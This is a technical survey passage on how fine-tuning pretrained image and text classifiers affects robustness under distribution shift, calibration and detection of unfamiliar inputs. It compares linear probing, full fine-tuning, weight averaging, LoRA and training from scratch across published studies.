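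A network with two inputs and one feature can show the damage from full fine-tuning. Its output is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. Every training example has $x_2 = 0$. Linear probing sets $v = 1$, which makes the output correct for every input. Full fine-tuning in very small steps changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, keeping $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant, and stops when $vb_1 = 1$.

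| Initial $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output for (1, 0), familiar | Output for (0, 1), new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1, from a linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the last gives the correct answer of 1 for the new input. Early stopping would not help the first network. Its output for the new input is correct only when $v = 1$, but at that point in training $b_1$ would be 1.41 and the output for the familiar input would be wrong.

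Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this. At every moment of fine-tuning, the error on shifted data satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shifted}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $w_\star$ is the correct linear function, and $\varphi$ measures how far the initial final layer is from the ideal one. $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted data vary in their least variable direction, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. $\varphi$ is usually large when the final layer is random, but if the features are poor, $\epsilon$ is also large and the bound guarantees nothing. Imperfect features also favour fine-tuning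 on familiar data, because no final layer on top of them can fit the data exactly.

### Linear probing before full fine-tuning

The remedy is to train the final layer first, with the features frozen, and then train all the weights. In the example, the second stage would have nothing to correct. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts, choosing learning rates and stopping points by accuracy on familiar data. They used a CLIP transformer for ImageNet. For the other tasks, they used 50-layer ResNets that had been pretrained contrastively or as part of CLIP.

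| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which closely imitate the original test sets. DomainNet accounts for a good part of the average gap under shift, which falls from 6.9 points to 5.0 without it. The DomainNet models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning reached 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%. Linear probing was also 4.9 points better on sketches, so full fine-tuning seems to have done poorly in general on this training set of only about 20,000 images.

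Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on the shifted test data, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when its learning rate and stopping point were chosen using those same data, which nobody could do in practice. This fits the theory, but direct measurements of the features support it less clearly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167, a much smaller contrast than the linear model suggests. Starting from a linear probe reduced both movements to about 0.001, which is good evidence that a well-chosen final layer protects the features.

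Later comparisons are less favourable to linear probing. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven tuning methods and found linear probing the least robust to new domains, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the most robust, at 73%. *LARGO* (2025) tested models on answering questions about images, which is not classification in the usual sense, and reports average accuracy under shift of 24.5% for linear probing and about 40% for methods that adapt the network. Kumar and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are weaker. A linear probe is robust only if its frozen features suffice for the task, and they may not for images unlike those used in pretraining.

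### Robustness that fades during training

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested networks after every epoch instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and JFT-pretrained networks on ImageNet. For the tests on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, they also trained the same architectures from random weights.

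The pretrained networks' effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. The networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any epoch, so stopping their training early would not have produced it.

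Accuracy on shifted images kept rising while effective robustness faded. It simply rose more slowly than the from-scratch line predicts, so someone who needs the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 should still train to the end. The line for that test is

$$\text{logit}(\beta) = 0.83\,\text{logit}(x) - 0.47$$

and it can be applied to the CIFAR-10 networks of Kumar and colleagues. For their fully fine-tuned network, with 97.3% ordinary accuracy, it predicts 92.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and the network scored 92.3%. For their linear probe, with 91.8%, it predicts 82.3%, and the probe scored 82.7%. Full fine-tuning's ten-point advantage on this shift therefore came from higher ordinary accuracy.

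Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness also faded when they trained only the last layer, so feature distortion cannot be the whole reason. Forgetting the pretraining task does not seem to be responsible either. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned to 92% on CIFAR-10 dropped from 69% to 39% on ImageNet. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional effective robustness. Training on the hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy.

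Fine-tuning does erase something useful. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 237 ImageNet test images that every ordinary comparison network got wrong, about a tenth of the images that all of those networks missed. The 237 images came from 198 classes and had no obvious pattern. By the end of fine-tuning, the network's predictions were much more like those of ordinary networks.

### Averaging the weights

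Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to recover much of the lost robustness after training. They begin with zero-shot CLIP, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and fine-tune it as usual to get $\theta_1$. Then they average the two networks weight by weight:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either of the two. They recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The table gives results for a large CLIP transformer, with shifted accuracy averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

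| Network | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the final layer tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy under shift by 4.8 points, even though the final layer was built from CLIP's text vectors and was good from the start. Fine-tuning can therefore do harm even without a random final layer. Averaging gave the best accuracy on both shifted and unshifted data.

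By a rough estimate, averaging preserves about a third of zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Zero-shot CLIP is 5.8 points above the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for this shift, the fully fine-tuned network is on the line, and the averaged network is 1.8 points above it. Part of the averaged network's gain in accuracy therefore comes from being better on ordinary images too.

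It is surprising that averaging the weights works, because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning apparently stays close enough to its starting point that accuracy remains high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. When only the final layer is fine-tuned, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits. Experiments in this setting suggest that the combination is more accurate because each classifier tends to determine the prediction where it is more often right. The zero-shot classifier has the larger gap between its top two logits on most shifted images, and the fine-tuned one has the larger gap on ImageNet.

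Averaging also helps on shifts other than variants of ImageNet. It added between 1.7 and 23.2 points on six such shifts, including 3.5 on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs, where zero-shot CLIP had less than 30% accuracy. However, averaging needs a starting network that can already classify. For encoders without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averaged a linear probe with the network fine-tuned from it.

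Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller CLIP network for ten epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between the two rates, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Someone who picks a learning rate by ImageNet accuracy would therefore miss the larger difference.

### Confidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage calibration even when accuracy under shift barely changes. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on ImageNet for ten epochs and tested it on the same five shifted datasets. CaRot, listed in the table, is their own method.

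| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.4% | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 57.5% | 0.088 | 0.219 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 59.9% | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned | 82.0% | 62.4% | 0.071 | 0.121 |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 62.6% | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted images by less than a percentage point but tripled the calibration error, so most of the harm is not visible from accuracy alone. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence on these images was about 79%, while its accuracy was 57.5%.

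Much of the fully fine-tuned network's calibration error under shift came from general overconfidence. A temperature fitted on ImageNet cut its ECE under shift from 0.219 to 0.126, about as much as weight averaging did, although only averaging also raised accuracy. Temperature scaling also lowered the ECE of the network that began with a linear probe, to 0.098, but raised CaRot's from 0.079 to 0.093. So when each network has its own temperature, CaRot is only slightly better calibrated than the simpler two-stage method.

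The two-stage network also had only five epochs of full fine-tuning, because the other five were spent on the probe, and this shorter schedule may explain part of its better calibration. With two other CLIP encoders, the two-stage method was worse calibrated under shift than ordinary fine-tuning. Its ECE was 0.327 against 0.280 with a ResNet-50, and 0.252 against 0.204 with a larger transformer.

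CaRot changes the training in three ways. It keeps CLIP's contrastive loss, matching each image to a description of its class. It adds a penalty that pushes the last projection of the image encoder towards an orthogonal matrix, so that the features vary in more directions. And it trains the network to match the predictions of a slowly changing copy of itself, the teacher, whose weights $\psi$ follow the network's weights $\theta$:

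$$\psi \leftarrow a\,\psi + (1-a)\,\theta$$

The teacher starts as the original CLIP and, with $a$ close to 1, moves away from it only gradually. Its probabilities are softer than the labels and vary with the difficulty of the image. Oh and colleagues derived both the teacher and an orthogonality penalty from a theoretical bound on error under shift, but nearly all of the calibration gain came from the teacher. Adding it to the contrastive loss cut the ECE under shift from 0.184 to 0.077, while adding the penalty as well left it at 0.079.

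Their comparison shows that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy good calibration within ten epochs. Whether a pretrained network eventually becomes as overconfident as one trained from scratch remains open, because the comparison includes no network trained from scratch and no schedule longer than ten epochs.

### Training fewer weights

One might expect a network to keep more of its pretraining if fewer of its weights can change. The most common method of this kind is LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

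$$W = W_0 + PQ$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix, $P$ might be 768 × 8 and $Q$ 8 × 768. Training then adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

The evidence that training fewer weights preserves robustness is weak. In the 2025 comparison of seven tuning methods, robustness to new domains was about the same for all of them except linear probing. For language models, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports higher average accuracy with LoRA (74.5%) than with full fine-tuning (71.8%), but it also reports that both shift the network's internal state in nearly the same direction for every input. The number of trained weights may matter less than how far training moves the network's outputs.

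Calibration can worsen even when all the network's weights stay fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) aims to correct overconfidence in models such as CLIP after prompt tuning, which changes only the class descriptions. Changing the descriptions changes the logits, and cross-entropy training favors larger logits regardless of which parameters are trained.

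Detection of unknown classes may respond differently to fine-tuning. The transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had a Mahalanobis AUROC 2.4 points higher after the full run than when they stopped it early. More training on the familiar classes probably drew each of them into a tighter cluster, which makes unknown classes easier to detect. But another fine-tuned network failed to flag fur seals, although its pretraining had included them, which suggests that fine-tuning can make detection harder when a new class closely resembles a familiar one.

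### Training both networks for a long time

If a pretrained network is tested only after a short fine-tuning run, as the 2019 networks were, its advantage may come from the short run. A fair comparison therefore needs a pretrained network that was fine-tuned for a long time and a network that was trained from scratch for a long time.

Three studies compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. Kaiming He and colleagues compared them on object detection, Andreassen and colleagues on accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, and Szczecina and colleagues on wrong labels. In the wrong-label comparison, the pretrained network stayed ahead.

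Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran half of this control. They tracked a network trained from scratch over many epochs. For pretrained networks, they compared full fine-tuning starting from a new final layer, a linear probe and a zero-shot classifier. The pretrained networks were similarly robust under other reasonable training settings, so a lucky choice of schedule is less likely to explain their robustness.

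Roschewitz and colleagues come closest to testing whether the calibration gap narrows as fine-tuning continues, but they kept only one version of each network, so they could not track the change. Measuring it would require varying the learning rate as well as the number of epochs, because ten epochs at a very low rate can leave a pretrained network almost unchanged.

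## Text classifiers

For text, researchers have mostly compared large pretrained networks with older, smaller ones. This makes the effect of pretraining harder to isolate than for images, where they can compare the same network with and without pretraining.

In pretraining, text models learn to predict words. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, learned by filling in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. RoBERTa has the same architecture and learned in much the same way from about ten times as much text. Many newer language models learn to predict the next word instead. To turn a pretrained model into a classifier, one adds a final layer and usually fine-tunes all the weights on labelled text. The classifier's confidence is again its largest softmax probability, not the certainty a chat model expresses in words.

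The usual baseline is a small convolutional network or an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. Both usually start with pretrained word vectors, such as GloVe or word2vec, which are computed from a large amount of text. But the layers that combine these vectors to represent sentences are not pretrained.

### Calibration on familiar and shifted text

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared BERT and RoBERTa, which have 110 million weights each, with two older networks built on GloVe vectors. DA has 382,000 weights and ESIM has 4 million. Each network trained on one dataset and was then tested on a second one for the same task:

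- In inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The networks trained on SNLI, and the shifted test was MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing.
- In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same. The shift was from Quora questions to tweets.
- In commonsense reasoning, it picks the most plausible of four continuations. The shift was from SWAG to HellaSWAG, which exploits known weaknesses of pretrained models.

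The table gives accuracy, followed by the ECE in percentage points.

| Test data | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, familiar | 84.6%, 1.0 | 88.3%, 1.3 | 90.0%, 2.5 | 91.2%, 1.9 |
| MNLI, shifted | 57.1%, 8.8 | 60.9%, 12.8 | 73.5%, 7.0 | 78.8%, 3.6 |
| Quora, familiar | 85.9%, 3.4 | 87.8%, 3.7 | 90.3%, 2.7 | 91.1%, 2.3 |
| Tweets, shifted | 83.4%, 9.8 | 84.0%, 8.4 | 87.6%, 8.5 | 86.7%, 9.6 |
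| SWAG, familiar | 46.8%, 6.0 | 52.1%, 7.0 | 79.4%, 2.5 | 82.5%, 1.8 |
| HellaSWAG, shifted | 32.5%, 40.4 | 32.1%, 19.6 | 34.5%, 12.6 | 41.7%, 11.9 |

The pretrained networks were usually better calibrated, but the older networks had lower expected calibration error (ECE) on SNLI, and ESIM had the lowest on tweets. On MNLI, higher accuracy could explain the whole gain in calibration, since BERT was 12.6 points more accurate than ESIM and its ECE was only 5.8 points lower.

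HellaSWAG is more informative, because BERT was hardly more accurate there than the older networks. Assuming the networks were overconfident throughout, BERT's mean confidence fell from 82% on SWAG to 47% on HellaSWAG, or 0.77 points for each point of accuracy lost. ESIM's fell from 59% to 52%, or 0.37 points for each point of accuracy lost, and DA's rose by about 20 points. BERT's confidence therefore fell much more in response to this shift, although ESIM's started lower and had less room to fall.

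Temperature scaling cut the ECE of both pretrained networks to about 1 point on all the familiar data. It roughly halved ECE on MNLI, but on HellaSWAG BERT's ECE rose slightly, from 12.6 to 12.8. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, so the familiar data did not indicate the correction needed. Desai and Durrett do not report temperature-scaled results for DA and ESIM, so, as with the 2019 image experiments, it is unclear how much of the pretrained networks' advantage would remain after recalibration.

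Label smoothing lowered RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG from 11.9 to 2.1 points but raised it on SWAG from 1.8 to 8.8. This is the usual trade-off when a method lowers confidence on all data.

### Confidence during fine-tuning

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, dispute that pretraining improves calibration. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, another pretrained transformer, and tracked accuracy and confidence during training. At first both rose, at different speeds, and the ECE fluctuated. After accuracy levelled off, confidence kept rising, and so did the ECE. Pretrained text classifiers thus become overconfident with longer training for the same reason as other networks, and good calibration after a few epochs may not last.

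They argue that earlier studies missed this because those studies used tasks on which accuracy was still improving. Larger models followed the same pattern, with extra size mostly raising confidence where accuracy had levelled off. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) likewise cites a 2021 study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained transformers gave more reliable predictions.

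Chen and colleagues also found that pretraining consistently raised the mean confidence of wrong predictions. This alone does not show that pretraining worsened calibration, because a more accurate classifier can be more confident in its mistakes without being worse calibrated. For example, a classifier that always reports 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its mean confidence in its mistakes is 95%. For an equally well calibrated classifier that always reports 70% confidence, the figure is 70%.

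Their results under distribution shift are harder to attribute to other causes. They fine-tuned T5 on MNLI and tested it on two difficult datasets, HANS and ANLI. The two sentences in each HANS pair share most of their words, whether or not the first implies the second. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists". ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool language models.

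| Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar | 86.5% | 94.9% | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| HANS | 55.1% | 92.4% | 37.3 | 28.9 |
| ANLI | 31.3% | 85.6% | 54.3 | 44.2 |

On HANS, accuracy fell by 31 points and confidence by less than 3. BERT's confidence had changed far more on HellaSWAG, so the HANS result does not extend to every pretrained network and every shift. The best remedy Chen and colleagues found was to train a model to predict whether the classifier's answers are right, which sharply lowered confidence in wrong answers.

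Language models are well calibrated when they predict masked words, but fine-tuning seems to spoil this, as *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* argues. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect calibration after training on text with cross-entropy, but not after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a classifier also uses cross-entropy, so the loss alone cannot explain the worse calibration. A more likely cause is the small dataset, which a large network can fit almost perfectly within a few passes.

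A classifier can also be well calibrated on familiar text and still use a poor decision rule. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five pretrained networks on eight tasks and counted the predictions that relied on words strongly associated with a label, such as "President" for world news. On news topics, 92 to 97% of predictions relied on such words, yet the ECE was only about 0.01.

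Their broader claim, that better calibrated networks rely more on such shortcuts, is less well supported. On question classification, BERT relied on them most and was also the worst calibrated. Some of their calibration figures also look doubtful. On a two-class sentiment task, the networks had F1 scores of roughly 90 to 95% but an ECE of 0.44 to 0.47. Confidence cannot fall below 50% with two classes, so an ECE that high would require nearly every prediction to be close to that minimum.

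### Accuracy on new kinds of text

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven datasets. They trained the models on one kind of text and tested them on another. The shifts included going from reviews of one cuisine to reviews of another, from telephone conversations to letters, and from short film reviews by experts to long ones by ordinary viewers. They concluded that pretrained transformers lose considerably less performance under such shifts than older models do.

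The most striking drops came in rating how similar two sentences are, which is not a classification task. When the sentences changed from image captions to video captions, an LSTM's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.94. The differences between classifiers were smaller. The table gives their accuracy before and after the shift, where the older networks used word2vec vectors.

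| Shift | LSTM | Convolutional | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert to ordinary film reviews | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Ordinary to expert film reviews | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| American to Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 89.6 → 88.6 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The second row is the best evidence of a gain beyond ordinary accuracy. The convolutional network and BERT were almost equally accurate on familiar reviews, but BERT did 4.6 points better on unfamiliar ones. When the shift was reversed, both lost 4.4 points. Averaged over all twelve pairs of cuisines, the four networks each lost 0.8 to 0.9 points. Much of the apparent advantage thus depends on the choice of shift and on using the LSTM as the baseline.

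Larger models were not always more robust. BERT Large lost 5.3 points when moved from expert to ordinary film reviews, slightly more than the 4.4 points BERT Base lost. RoBERTa, also a large model, lost only 2.8. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its larger and more varied pretraining data helped. The amount of text cannot fully explain the transformers' advantage, since GloVe was trained on about 840 billion words and word fragments and BERT on about 3 billion.

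### Rare counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, compared pretrained BERT with BERT trained from random weights, which neither Desai and Durrett nor Hendrycks and colleagues had done. They studied shortcuts based on shared words. In MNLI, a sentence usually follows from another if it repeats the other's words, and HANS tests whether a classifier relies on this. In the Quora data, questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. PAWS includes pairs that share words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

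| Network | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| ESIM | 78.1% | 49.1% | 85.3% | 38.9% |
| BERT Base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS well above chance but did not improve it on PAWS. ESIM beat the randomly initialized BERT by 10 points on MNLI, so a large transformer trained from scratch is a weak baseline for text, much as a ViT is for images. But ESIM was also at chance on HANS, so choosing a better baseline would not remove the gain from pretraining on that dataset.

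The gain came from a few training examples. Among MNLI's 393,000 pairs, 727 break the pattern: every word of the second sentence appears in the first, yet the second does not follow. Tu and colleagues removed the non-matching pairs with the most shared words and retrained the models. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models were near chance on HANS, while removing as many pairs at random did no harm. So pretraining had helped the networks learn from rare counterexamples, rather than teaching them to ignore shared words. This fits the finding on images that pretraining does not correct a bias unless the training data contain some exceptions.

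The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples, but those in PAWS seem harder to learn from. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on the two test collections. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they reached only about 90% on PAWS, even with 11,990 examples. Training BERT on several related tasks at once raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from the Quora data eliminated most of that gain.

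Longer fine-tuning improved BERT's accuracy on HANS, which kept rising until about the tenth epoch, although its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three. The loss on held-out data rose meanwhile. Tu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to falling confidence, but Chen and colleagues' later measurements point to growing confidence in wrong answers. If that is the cause, the extra epochs that improve accuracy on rare cases also worsen calibration, and no single stopping point is best for both.

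### Recognizing unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues also used the confidence of film-review classifiers to detect text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts and news sentences. The table gives the AUROC.

| Classifier | All five sources | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54% | 17% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 49% | 44% |
| Convolutional with GloVe | 73% | 64% |
| BERT Base | 88% | 83% |
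| RoBERTa | 89% | 90% |

Some older models performed near chance, but the convolutional model did better, so the gain from pretraining is closer to 16 points than to 40. The bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, was usually more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews, possibly because it adds up evidence from every word. A long post can therefore produce large logits even if it expresses no opinion of a film. With a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar texts, the pretrained transformers still wrongly flagged many film reviews, 33% for BERT Base and 43% for RoBERTa.

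Later work replaced confidence with distances between features and got much better results. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) applied the Mahalanobis score to RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning.

| Familiar text → unfamiliar text | AUROC, not fine-tuned | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → sentence pairs for inference | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary film reviews → expert film reviews | 99.6% | 89.3% |
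| News topics → other news topics | 55.0% | 87.7% |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa separated text from different sources almost perfectly but could barely detect new topics within the same source. A score based on the nearest familiar examples detected new topics better, reaching 81.6% without fine-tuning and 92.5% with it. The pretrained features put all text from one source into a single cluster, and fine-tuning splits that cluster by class. This makes new classes easier to detect, but text from other sources then tends to fall between the class clusters, where it is harder to detect.

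The near-perfect scores therefore measure how well RoBERTa distinguishes sources, which is not always what a user needs. Expert film reviews differ in style from ordinary ones, but the labels "positive" and "negative" still apply. After training on ordinary reviews, BERT classified 87.6% of expert reviews correctly, so a detector that rejected every expert review would discard mostly correct answers.

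Fine-tuning for fewer epochs is a compromise between preserving the pretrained features and classifying accurately. With one training method, the AUROC on the inference pairs fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. Linear probing leaves the features intact, but it reached only 61% accuracy on the newsgroup topics, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues tested no network trained from scratch, so their results don't measure how much pretraining improves detection.

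### Pretraining on the target text alone

Pretraining differs from training from scratch in two ways, the extra text and the task of predicting words. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, separated them by pretraining on the text of the target dataset and nothing else, then fine-tuning on the same text with its labels. They used ELECTRA, a small transformer that learns to spot words that another network has replaced. They measured the share of the usual benefit that this recovers:

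$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{target text}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}{\text{score}_{\text{standard}} - \text{score}_{\text{random}}}$$

The standard network had been pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Five of the ten tasks show the range.

| Task | Random weights | Target text only | Standard pretraining | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.8% | 94.3% | 93.7% | 131% |
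| Yahoo question topics | 61.9% | 65.3% | 64.6% | 127% |
| PAWS paraphrases | 50.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 100% |
| MNLI inference | 65.5% | 78.4% | 82.3% | 77% |
| Linking words between sentences | 17.0% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 71% |

The average over all ten tasks was 103.7%, so for ordinary accuracy the outside text was mostly unnecessary. With the larger RoBERTa, pretraining on the target text beat pretraining on books and Wikipedia on five of the ten tasks. But the standard RoBERTa in this comparison had a shortened pretraining run, and a longer run on more text might have restored its lead. Outside text mattered more for commonsense reasoning. On SWAG, the target text alone recovered 71% of the benefit with ELECTRA and 41% with RoBERTa.

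Krishna and colleagues report neither calibration error nor accuracy on shifted versions of the tasks. Equal accuracy on the original tasks does not guarantee that the two kinds of network behave alike elsewhere. On MNLI, exactly one of the two was right on 14.8% of the examples, compared with 6 to 7% for two networks with the same pretraining. Outside text might still matter for robustness, since RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did better than BERT on HANS and on shifted film reviews.

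Some newer work does not include a network trained from scratch. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) studies text classification when class frequencies change, using BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which all start from pretrained weights. For images, Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks both from scratch and from pretrained weights, then recalibrated both. An equivalent test for text would add a network pretrained only on the target text and fit a separate temperature for each network.
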